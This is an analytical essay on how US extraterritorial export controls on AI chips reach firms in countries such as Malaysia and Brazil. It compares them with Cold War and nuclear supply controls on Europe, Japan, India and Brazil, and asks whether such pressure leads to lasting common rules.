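# Extraterritorial enforcement of AI rules and how India, Brazil and the Gulf states respond

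## How one country's rules reach into another, and how to judge the effect

An extraterritorial measure is a rule that one state applies to people or firms outside its territory. The United States relies on such measures more than any other country, and since 2022 it has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. A firm in Penang or São Paulo may need the US government's permission to buy or resell a server with these chips. Since November 2026, it may also need permission to rent out computing time on a server it already owns.

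The permission comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Most of its chip rules exist to deny technology to a rival, chiefly China. Making AI systems safe is a separate aim, but the chip rules could affect it, because a serious agreement on AI safety would probably need the countries that buy chips and host data centres as well as the few that design them. The chip controls are giving the buyers their first experience of American rule-making on AI, which might draw them into lasting common rules or convince them to stay out of them.

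### Sanctions, licences and the foreign direct product rule

Sanctions apply to people and companies. Primary sanctions bind a state's own citizens, firms and banks, and anyone acting on its soil. For example, an American bank may not move money for a listed Iranian company. Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. If an Indian refinery pays an Iranian seller in rupees through an Indian bank, the United States can cut both the refinery and the bank off from the dollar system. It does not formally forbid the trade, but it makes foreign firms choose between the Iranian market and the far larger American one.

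Export controls continue to apply to an item after it moves to another country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the agency's regulations that defines their reach, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign goods that contain enough controlled US content or were made with certain US technology, software or equipment. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

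A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. It still needs US permission wherever a direct export would. The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from US export law if its controlled US content is below 25 per cent of its value for most destinations, or below 10 per cent for a handful such as Cuba and North Korea. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a US part generally counts as controlled content only if sending the part itself to the product's final destination would require a licence or a formal exception from one.

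Other controls depend on the buyer. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. It includes parties outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one round of additions that included five parties in India, two in Malaysia and one in Singapore. BIS's reasons for these additions included the diversion of US goods to Russia. BIS requires a licence to send those parties any item covered by US export law and, with some exceptions, presumes that it will refuse.

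The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is the instrument with the longest reach. It subjects foreign-made items to US export law because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has at least ten versions of the rule, and most apply based on what went into making the product, what the product is, and where or to whom it is going. A product meets the first condition if it, or an essential piece of equipment in the plant that made it (including testing equipment), is the "direct product" of listed technology or software. One essential machine can therefore bring a factory's products under the rule even if the factory has no American owner, employees or components.

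### One server, four countries

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, a firm in Malaysia builds it into a server, and a data centre in Brazil buys the server.

The design files are in California, so US law covers them as it covers anything on US soil, and sending them to Taiwan is an export of technology. If that export needs a licence and the designer doesn't get one, American prosecutors can easily pursue the designer. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*, a guide for its staff, gives the civil maximum as $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before yearly adjustment for inflation. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges.

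The finished chip has never been in the United States. The US government claims jurisdiction under the advanced computing version of the FDPR because the chip is on the control list and the foundry made it with US design software, in a plant full of US-derived equipment. The rule applies when the exporter knows that the chip is bound for "any location worldwide", a condition that every exporter meets. The foundry cannot easily argue that it thought the chip was harmless, because BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or packaging company is a controlled data-centre chip. A rule that BIS (2026) issued in April mentions only a few ways to overcome this presumption, which depend on approved or authorised chip designers and approved packagers. A Taiwanese firm faces the same statutory fines as a Californian one, but it probably fears losing American machines, spare parts and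 service more.

Shipping the chip to Malaysia is a re-export, governed by the Department of Commerce's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. No licence is needed under the rule if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company is subject to an older licence requirement, which applies because its parent is Chinese. BIS issued guidance to that effect in 2026, and a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had stood since 2023, according to a Quartz (2026) story on Chinese AI firms that may have bought top Nvidia processors through such subsidiaries.

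The server is a new product made in Malaysia, but it can fall under US jurisdiction even if its US content is below the de minimis limit. Suppose it is worth $400,000 and contains $60,000 of controlled parts made in the United States. The US share is 15 per cent, which is below the limit for Brazil but above the limit for Cuba. The Taiwanese chips account for most of the value but do not count as US-origin content. However, the FDPR is a separate ground of jurisdiction, and BIS lists computers built around such chips next to the chips themselves. If US technology or US-derived equipment went into making the server, as is very likely, the Malaysian firm needs a US licence to sell it to a Brazilian-owned data centre. It must also check that the buyer is not on the Entity List. A firm that ships in breach of these rules risks a fine, which the US government may struggle to collect, and a place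 on the Entity List, which could put an assembler of American-designed servers out of business.

The last step involves no shipment. Some months later, the Brazilian data centre rents much of its capacity to a company headquartered in China. The November 2026 rule treats this as an end use that needs a licence, and the data centre's owner or operator has to apply for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, notes that the control covers such later changes of use even where the present holder had no part in the original sale, and that the de minimis rule provides no exemption. So a Brazilian company needs US permission to sell this service from Brazil to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already doing this on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".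 The Department of Commerce also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS does enforce these rules against foreign firms. In 2023 Seagate, a maker of hard drives incorporated in Ireland, agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The drives were ordinary goods that needed no licence for most customers. They fell under the FDPR because Seagate had coated the disks, in Singapore, on machines that were the direct product of controlled technology. But a foreign firm with no property in the United States and no need for more American equipment could ignore the penalty. Few buyers of AI chips are in that position, because they will want the next generation of chips too.

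### Whether international law permits this

A state may regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals. Lawyers also accept, though these grounds are more disputed, that it may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home or harms its nationals, and that it may punish a few universal crimes. The "protective principle", also more disputed, covers acts abroad by foreigners against a state's security, and its textbook cases are espionage and counterfeiting the currency. A Malaysian firm's sale of American goods to a Brazilian firm fits neither territory nor nationality, because international law gives a nationality to people, companies and ships but has no settled category of American goods. The remaining grounds are effects and security, and in practice the United States relies on security.

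*Out of Control*, Charlynn Teter's summer 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, argues that parts of the FDPR go beyond that justification. She does not object to the rule as it stood from 1959 until 2019, when it covered sensitive products going to particular destinations. She also thinks international law would probably defer to versions that name specific dangerous items, even if they apply to a great many buyers. Her reasoning therefore suggests that applying the rule to the AI chip in the example is fairly defensible. She objects to the Entity List versions, which began in 2020 with Huawei and which, as she reads them, cover almost any product made with the relevant US technology, including old laptops and games consoles. She reasons that BIS would have put laptops on the control list if they were a security threat.

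Teter's second criticism concerns the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least half. The rule covers a firm in which a British owner holds half and fifty listed companies hold 1 per cent each, but not one in which a single listed company holds 49 per cent and scattered shareholders hold the rest, even though goods are more likely to leak from the second. Washington then suspended the rule for a year in return for China's easing of its limits on rare earth exports. Teter takes this as a sign of bad faith, because a government would not suspend a measure it believed its safety depended on in exchange for a concession. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

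She treats three Entity List versions as having no limit on the product, but BIS's published text limits one of them, the "footnote 5" rule, to chipmaking equipment. Her bad-faith argument is also weaker than she needs, because states regularly trade real security measures for other security gains, and rare earths go into weapons. Her point about ordinary consumer goods is harder to answer.

The United States first cites the protective principle and the security exception in world trade rules, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. It reads those words as leaving the judgement to each state alone. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that a state must invoke the exception in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security one. In support of the November 2026 rule,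 the Department of Commerce argues that rented computing power can serve weapons design and cyber-espionage as well as owned chips can, which makes control of remote access a "logical extension" of control over the chips. Defenders also argue that nobody has to use American technology and that those who do accept its conditions. That argument is less persuasive because the conditions change, and a factory owner who bought a machine in 2015 did not agree to the rules of 2020.

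No court is likely to settle the matter, so the practical test of these rules will be how other governments behave. The International Court of Justice cannot hear the case unless the United States agrees. At the World Trade Organization, a losing party can appeal to an appellate body that has no members because the United States has blocked appointments. American judges defer heavily to the government on national security, and in 2022 a federal appeals court read the export control statute broadly when a textile company challenged its place on the Entity List.

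### Why chokepoints give leverage, and why using them wears it out

The standard account of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who named it "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks of finance, data and production grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs institutions that can do both, and in export control the United States has them in BIS. The theory fits AI chips well because a handful of American firms supply the leading designs and the design software, and the foundries depend on American equipment. A rule aimed at a few companies therefore binds buyers nearly everywhere.

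The same theory explains why using this power weakens it. A buyer stays with the hub as long as its advantage in price and quality is worth more than the expected loss from a cut-off, which is the chance of being cut off multiplied by the damage it would do. Every use of the chokepoint raises all buyers' estimates of that chance, even those of buyers who were not the target. Some then pay for a second supplier, which improves as it gains customers and so shrinks the hub's advantage. Teter expects foreign manufacturers to drift away from US technology for this reason. Leverage over chips should decline slowly, because developing a rival to the best AI chips takes many years and a great deal of money, whereas a bank can open an account in another currency within weeks.

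### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

Under what might be called the convergence hypothesis, common rules start with unilateral pressure. Firms in the country that moves first lose sales to foreign competitors not bound by the rule, so they lobby their government to spread it. Governments under pressure see their companies complying anyway and want a say in drafting the rules. They also set up licensing offices, which tend to remain after the original reason for them is gone. If this is right, states under pressure should within some years pass their own laws, enforce them when American attention is elsewhere, and take part in a standing body. Common rules on AI safety would also require them to accept duties unrelated to keeping chips from China, such as testing powerful models or reporting accidents.

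Under the estrangement hypothesis, governments draw the opposite lesson from the same pressure. They conclude that depending on the United States is dangerous and that American proposals on AI are disguised attempts to deny them technology. The hypothesis predicts that they will spend public money on alternative suppliers, and that compliance will rise and fall with the number of American inspections. It also predicts that they will stay away from talks on AI safety convened by Washington, or join only as token members.

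Both hypotheses predict compliance in the early years, because there are few alternatives to buy. A Malaysian or Brazilian firm filling in US licence forms in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for either. Better evidence comes when the pressure lifts or a good substitute appears. One country can also fit both hypotheses, by signing the agreement and paying for the substitute.

A middle power under an extraterritorial measure has roughly six responses open to it, and most governments mix them.

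- It can write a similar rule of its own, with its own licences and penalties. This is the best sign of convergence, provided that somebody enforces the law.
- It can join a club, such as Pax Silica, the US-led group of states launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains of AI.
- It can bargain for an exemption, offering investment or safeguards in exchange for chips. The rule itself stays as it was, and the next administration may not honour the deal.
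- It can comply quietly, leaving its firms to deal with BIS while the government passes no law and makes no comment.
- It can hedge, which means keeping access to rival suppliers so as not to depend on one.
- It can resist, by protesting, by forbidding its firms to obey, or by looking away from diversion, the passing of chips or computing power from an approved buyer to a barred one.

An arrangement counts as durable if it survives a change of government in the state that pushed it. This test suits the subject because American chip policy changes so quickly. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and its successor dropped it that May. A regime, meaning a set of shared rules that several states apply through their own law or institutions, ought to withstand such a reversal. The test is crude because an agreement can survive even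 if nobody applies it, so what its members still do under it also matters. The test is also slow, since no arrangement made since January 2025, including Pax Silica and every chip deal of the past two years, has yet faced a change of government in Washington.

### Which states count

A non-aligned middle power is a state that has influence in its region or in particular sectors, is not a US treaty ally, and keeps working ties with both the United States and its rivals. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia fit this definition well enough, as do Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose influence comes from energy, capital and, increasingly, data centres.

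The label "non-aligned" fits several of these countries awkwardly. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, yet it appears on the same list of diversion risks as Malaysia and Brazil. Singapore has no such treaty but hosts American warships, and its influence comes from its port and banks rather than its size. The Gulf monarchies trade heavily with China but rely on American forces for protection, so refusing Washington is riskier for them than for Brazil. Brazil has been a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States since 2019, a legal status that carries no promise of defence. India rejects alliances on principle and buys Russian arms, but it belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. A government's dependence on Washington for security may predict its response better than whether it calls itself non-aligned.

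## Cold War controls: the Soviet pipeline, Toshiba and India's supercomputer

For more than forty years the United States tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc by agreement with its allies. When the allies would not go as far as it wanted, it sometimes applied its own law to their companies. Other countries wrote some of the American demands into their own laws and openly defied others.

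### A committee without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the late 1980s it had sixteen members: Japan and fifteen NATO states, including the United States. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" not based on a treaty. The members kept three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with a possible military use. A government whose company wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country asked the others for an exception, and a single refusal blocked the sale. Each government could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the industrial list.

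CoCom had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It could not impose penalties, so enforcement depended on national customs officers and courts. A government that expected CoCom to reject an export could allow it without asking. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then relented because the Soviets could get such presses from France, which had exported them without consulting CoCom. CoCom still rejected the American sale because France had never admitted to its own.

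American pressure helped create CoCom. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American military and economic aid in 1949, and in the Battle Act of 1951 Congress threatened to end aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc. The aid shrank after 1955 while Europe's trade with the East grew, but CoCom survived changes of government in Washington and operated under ten American presidents.

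*Economic Containment*, a history of CoCom by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, is mainly about how the committee's members managed to cooperate. They agreed that weapons technology should not reach Moscow but disagreed about how much else to withhold. In *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990), Mastanduno notes that American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than their allies did. Of the 214 categories on the US control list in the late 1980s, only 124 matched CoCom's. The United States was also the only member that claimed a say over re-exports.

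### The pipeline ban of 1982

The worst quarrel was over a 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia that would bring 40 billion cubic metres of Soviet gas a year to Western Europe. In 1981 Western European companies and banks were preparing to equip and finance it. *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for the US Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), estimated that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines would total $10 billion to $15 billion over five years. Britain alone had 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts at risk, according to The Spectator (1982). The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology. The administration could do little through CoCom to stop the project, because the allies did not regard most of the equipment as strategic. France gave that reason for not referring a sale of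 electronic flow controls to the committee.

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. General Electric lost a $175 million order for rotors and other compressor parts that European compressor makers relied on. But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under a General Electric licence, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies working under American licences, even for contracts they had already signed. The reasoning resembles that of today's foreign direct product rule.

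European companies began to comply, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019), but then their governments told them not to. On 22 July France ordered its companies to deliver on schedule. In early August Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order four companies to honour their contracts, and later added two more. Dresser France's Texan owner told it to stop work, while the French industry ministry invoked a 1959 requisition law to make it supply 21 compressors. Italy and West Germany announced that their contracts would stand.

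In late August a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, and the US government barred Dresser France and its French partner Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology. On 31 August four senior officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. British, Italian and West German companies that shipped their equipment over the next few weeks lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and technology.

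Reagan lifted both bans on 13 November. His advisers had debated the decision four days earlier, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982). Secretary of State George Shultz expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline and did not want the sanctions still in place when they did, because that would look like failure. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called what the allies had offered so far "an agreement to consider an agreement". He wanted to suspend the June measures rather than cancel them, to keep some leverage until the allies made firm commitments.

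The allies had promised to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to work towards common terms for export credit. Reagan presented this in a radio address as a victory for all the allies (Reagan Library, 1982). A reporter suggested to him that same day that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing" (Reagan Library, 1982).

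The White House directive *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), issued on 29 November, set out what Reagan wanted from the allied studies. The allies were to buy no Soviet gas beyond what they had contracted for from the pipeline's first line, and to accept controls on advanced oil and gas equipment. NATO, CoCom, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Energy Agency took part in the studies. By February 1983, the gas studies had "seriously lost momentum", according to *East-West Energy Studies* (Martin, 1983), a memo from a member of the National Security Council staff.

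The results appear in *Public Information Strategy for Highlighting Results of East-West Economic Work Program* (1983), a US government paper from the CIA's archive. The allies agreed to avoid "undue dependence" on any one gas supplier, to encourage their companies to negotiate for Norwegian and North American gas, and to review their progress every year. They also agreed to study whether they needed controls on further high technology. The paper was meant to show the programme in a good light, but it says that most of the conclusions were not binding. Only the commitments made in CoCom and on export credit governed individual countries' actions.

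The credit agreement was a real gain because it set a minimum rate of 12.4 per cent on government loans to the Soviet Union. But by May 1982, before Reagan extended the ban, the OECD had already agreed to raise the rate. State Department officials were then offering not to extend the ban in return for concessions on credit. The threat of an extension may have achieved more than the ban itself, although Weinberger insisted that the allies would not have moved at all unless they had been hurt.

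The United States had a good deal of leverage. Weinberger told the November meeting that most observers thought Alsthom-Atlantique would need at least two years to replace General Electric. Margaret Thatcher, in a written answer in Hansard (1982), spoke of the "heavy penalties" that British companies had been incurring. The ban still failed because governments could overrule their companies and had strong reasons to do so. They were in a recession and wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and many of their officials thought trade with Moscow was good for peace.

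American conduct also made defiance easier to justify. Reagan went on selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up turbine orders. In 1981 he had asked Japan to keep the Japanese company Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days after Japan's prime minister agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor Caterpillar to make the same export, as the Center on Global Energy Policy recounts. The licence did forbid using Caterpillar's machines on the European pipeline, according to Hardt and Gold, and the December ban then covered them too. Still, by February 1982 Japan's export bank had cleared Komatsu's sale.

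### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Five years later the United States pressured Japan and Norway, and both changed their laws. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers and software to run them. The machines could shape ship's propellers thirty feet across. The companies told their licensing authorities that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, these with five axes, for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling equipment.

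American officials believed the Soviet navy used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it is hard to trust any of the figures.

A Detroit newspaper broke the story in April 1987, and Congress was soon considering a bill to bar all Toshiba imports for at least two years. Toshiba earned about a tenth of its sales in the United States, and Kongsberg was working on missiles for the US Navy, so both had a lot to lose. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager, and proposed a law extending the time limit for prosecuting export offences from two years to ten. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. It also raised the maximum prison term for offenders from three years to five and promised to increase its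 inspectors from 34 to 80. The National Academies describe the older Japanese system as built largely on trust, with officials relying on companies to fill in their applications truthfully.

The old law was weak. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court convicted the company and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the first sales. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out before the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court fined the company $15,000.

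Congress punished the sellers even though Japan and Norway were already reforming their laws. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 banned all imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, except under contracts made before 30 June 1987. A customs ruling reproduced in TariffLens' *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception (19 CFR 12.142(b)(2))* quotes the provision. American talking points from September 1987, released by the CIA (1987), credited both countries with strengthening their laws. Reagan argued that month, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), that the real problem lay in national control systems and that allied governments had to fix it. Tokyo objected to the sanctions on similar grounds and warned that they would set back its own enforcement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

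Japan and Norway gave way, as Europe had not over the pipeline, mainly because they already accepted the rule. Their companies had lied to their own officials to evade a control both governments had agreed to in CoCom, and nobody disputed that submarines were a military matter. Reform also required little more than some inspectors, longer sentences and embarrassment for a few executives, whereas in 1982 the United States had asked its allies to give up billions in orders for a policy they thought mistaken. The cases also differed in other ways, including how much the companies depended on American customers, so they cannot show how much each factor mattered.

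Exposure also mattered. A Norwegian inquiry named French, West German and Italian companies as suspects in similar sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, but the 1988 sanctions did not apply to any of them.

### A Cray for the monsoon

India was not a member of CoCom and faced the controls as a buyer. In the mid-1980s it wanted at least two supercomputers from the American company Cray Research to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India, which had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, would use them to design nuclear weapons, or that its friends the Soviets would get access. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported.

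India asked for the two-processor X-MP-24. Washington would release only the single-processor X-MP-14, and India settled for it in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month a minister assured parliament that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. His answer, in the records of the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house, also mentions an undertaking by the two governments to consult regularly so that American supercomputer exports kept pace with technology and with "India's increasing capability", which meant India could hope to buy better computers as it got better at building them.

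Cray officials said that the safeguards would prevent diversion, according to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a reposted press article. The computer went to a government weather centre in New Delhi in 1988. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) describes strict conditions of sale and "direct" American security that lasted until 1994. India had accepted a foreign government's guard over a computer on its soil for about six years, which is more intrusive than a licence or a signed promise not to re-export.

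Also in 1988, India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). Within three years it had built the PARAM supercomputer for 37 crore rupees (370 million). An advanced Cray cost up to 30 crore, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). By 1996 C-DAC had sold thirty PARAM machines, four of them abroad, according to *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 article reproduced on the India Environment Portal. Many Indians conclude that American export denials created India's supercomputer industry. A 1990s chronology in the Archives at NCBS, an Indian research institute, lists these events under the heading "Reverse impact of a denial regime".

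The same chronology, however, shows that an aeronautics laboratory in Bangalore had already proved in 1986 that parallel computing, in which many processors share one task, was feasible in India. India did get a Cray two years later, although the United States had refused it a larger one. PARAM used the parallel approach with processors bought from abroad, so C-DAC did not need to make the hardest component itself.

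Each X-MP processor could in theory perform a little over 0.2 billion calculations a second, so the X-MP-24 that India was refused would have managed a little under 0.5 billion. By 1998 C-DAC was selling PARAM machines rated at 2 billion, according to Business Standard. That is more than four times the refused Cray's theoretical speed, but it came over ten years later, and a parallel machine gets near its rated speed only on problems that divide neatly among its processors. When C-DAC finished the much faster PARAM 10000, the India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* noted that American machines could run ten times as fast. India's weather service, for which the government had wanted the X-MP-24, was planning in 1998 to spend about 50 crore rupees on another Cray.

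American export denials probably did more to protect India's supercomputer industry than to create it. In 1991 a new American limit on the speed of exported computers forced Cray to abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science. Washington withdrew the limit in 1993, once computers of that speed were commercially available, and by then PARAM existed. When Cray returned to the Indian market in 1996, it alarmed local makers, who had been sheltered from their strongest competitor. The denials also gave politicians a reason to fund a machine that cost more to develop than a Cray cost to buy. India gained engineers and a fallback, but it still wanted American computers.

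### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. From January 1994 its members could no longer veto one another's exports, and on 31 March they dissolved it with no successor ready. In September 1995 they admitted Russia and four former Soviet allies to talks on a replacement, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body those talks produced. Twenty-eight states agreed to establish the Arrangement that December, and members adopted its founding document in July 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). India did not join until 2017.

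Wassenaar's members share lists of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales, but each government decides for itself what to license. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* traces this principle to CoCom's last months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists the lack of a veto among the main differences from CoCom.

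Under the looser rules, governments soon treated the same customers differently. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of all licence applications to sell machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. American Machinist is a trade paper that favours American toolmakers, but its complaint is plausible. The Chinese buyers still obtained their machines, and American companies became known as unreliable suppliers.

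## Nuclear and missile supply controls on India and Brazil

Unlike CoCom, whose members withheld goods from a declared rival, nuclear suppliers applied their rules to nearly every buyer, friendly or not. A country could buy reactors and fuel if it opened all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. Proposals for a nuclear-style AI regime often copy this exchange. The United States wrote the inspection requirement into law in 1978, and the main suppliers adopted it jointly in 1992. Brazil eventually met the requirement. Suppliers have been free to sell to India since 2008, even though it has never done so.

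Supply controls can delay a programme without changing the government's aims, so a delay does not show that the government has complied with the rule or accepted it permanently.

### India's test and the London club

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. The other members forgo them and accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each state's nuclear material against its records. India and Brazil refused to sign because they thought the treaty was discriminatory. In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on India's promise to use it peacefully, without requiring inspections.

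Suppliers that belonged to the treaty were only then agreeing on common rules, as Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired the suppliers' 1992 meeting, recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They would require inspection of their exports and of any nuclear material made with them, but the buyer could still run other reactors without inspection. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty and did not take part.

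After India's test, France, the Soviet Union, the United States and four other suppliers began meeting in London. By September 1977 their Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had fifteen members and had adopted guidelines. Members agreed to hold back on selling plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, since either process can yield material for bombs. Some also wanted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of everything nuclear in the buyer's country, including what it had built itself, but others refused. The group then did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak believes this was mainly because some suppliers had a commercial interest in keeping the conditions loose.

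Developing countries called the group a cartel. Strulak thinks this is unfair, but he acknowledges that the members aimed their rules mainly at the global South.

### The 1978 Act and the fuel for Tarapur

Some suppliers adopted the full-scope condition on their own, Canada in 1976 and Australia and Sweden in 1977. The United States followed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. In its statement of purpose, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978) promises that the country will "act reliably" in supplying reactors and fuel to nations with effective non-proliferation policies. After a two-year grace period, a country that the treaty did not class as a nuclear-weapon state could buy American reactors or fuel only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, even under a contract signed long before. The Act also strengthened the American veto over the reprocessing of spent fuel abroad.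 US law thus applied to plutonium produced in foreign reactors from American uranium, much as the foreign direct product rule now applies to foreign-made chips.

India's two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, were the first serious test. General Electric had built them, and in 1963 the United States had promised to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but kept other sites closed. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two shipments totalling 38 tons. President Carter overrode it because the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and he wanted India's goodwill. He also feared that if the United States broke the contract, India would end the inspections at Tarapur. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

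In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, under the existing inspections. India kept the reactors running and its other sites closed to inspectors. It also resented Congress for changing the terms of a signed contract. In a 1981 audit, GAO, Congress's auditor, judged that the Act had achieved little in the short term, partly because it was not "widely accepted abroad". *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, published by the Wisconsin Project in the 1980s, argued that American controls could still hold India to peaceful uses if Washington applied them vigorously and "in league with India's other nuclear suppliers". But those suppliers had not agreed to the condition.

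### From one country's law to a group rule

Poland and Czechoslovakia adopted full-scope safeguards in 1978, but Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990. The Gulf War of 1991 exposed a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the NPT. NSG members had sold Iraq much of the equipment, some of it dual-use machinery that their lists did not cover. Strulak considers this discovery a major reason for the group's revival.

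Twenty-six states attended the Nuclear Suppliers Group's meeting in The Hague in March 1991. A year later in Warsaw, the group's 27 members agreed to control some 65 dual-use items. They also agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new nuclear exports to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states, except in exceptional cases (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). The NPT's members, including many buyers of nuclear technology, endorsed this condition at their 1995 conference, according to the group's *The history of the NSG*.

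The group adopted the condition as a common rule fourteen years after the American Act made it national law. Exporters already bound by the condition had a commercial reason to spread it, as the convergence hypothesis predicts, and Strulak says the group meant its common conditions to deny any supplier an unfair advantage. But these exporters had the same reason throughout the 1980s, when attempts even to open a discussion failed. Persuading the other suppliers took the shock of Iraq and better relations between East and West after the Cold War.

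The group rule was harder for India to evade than the American law had been. When the 1963 agreement ran out in 1993, France stopped supplying Tarapur. But the plant's two small reactors needed only one willing seller, and India still obtained fuel. China, which was then outside the group, sold it fuel from 1995. In 2001 Russia, a member, shipped more on grounds of reactor safety, over the objections of other members.

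### Brazil's parallel programme

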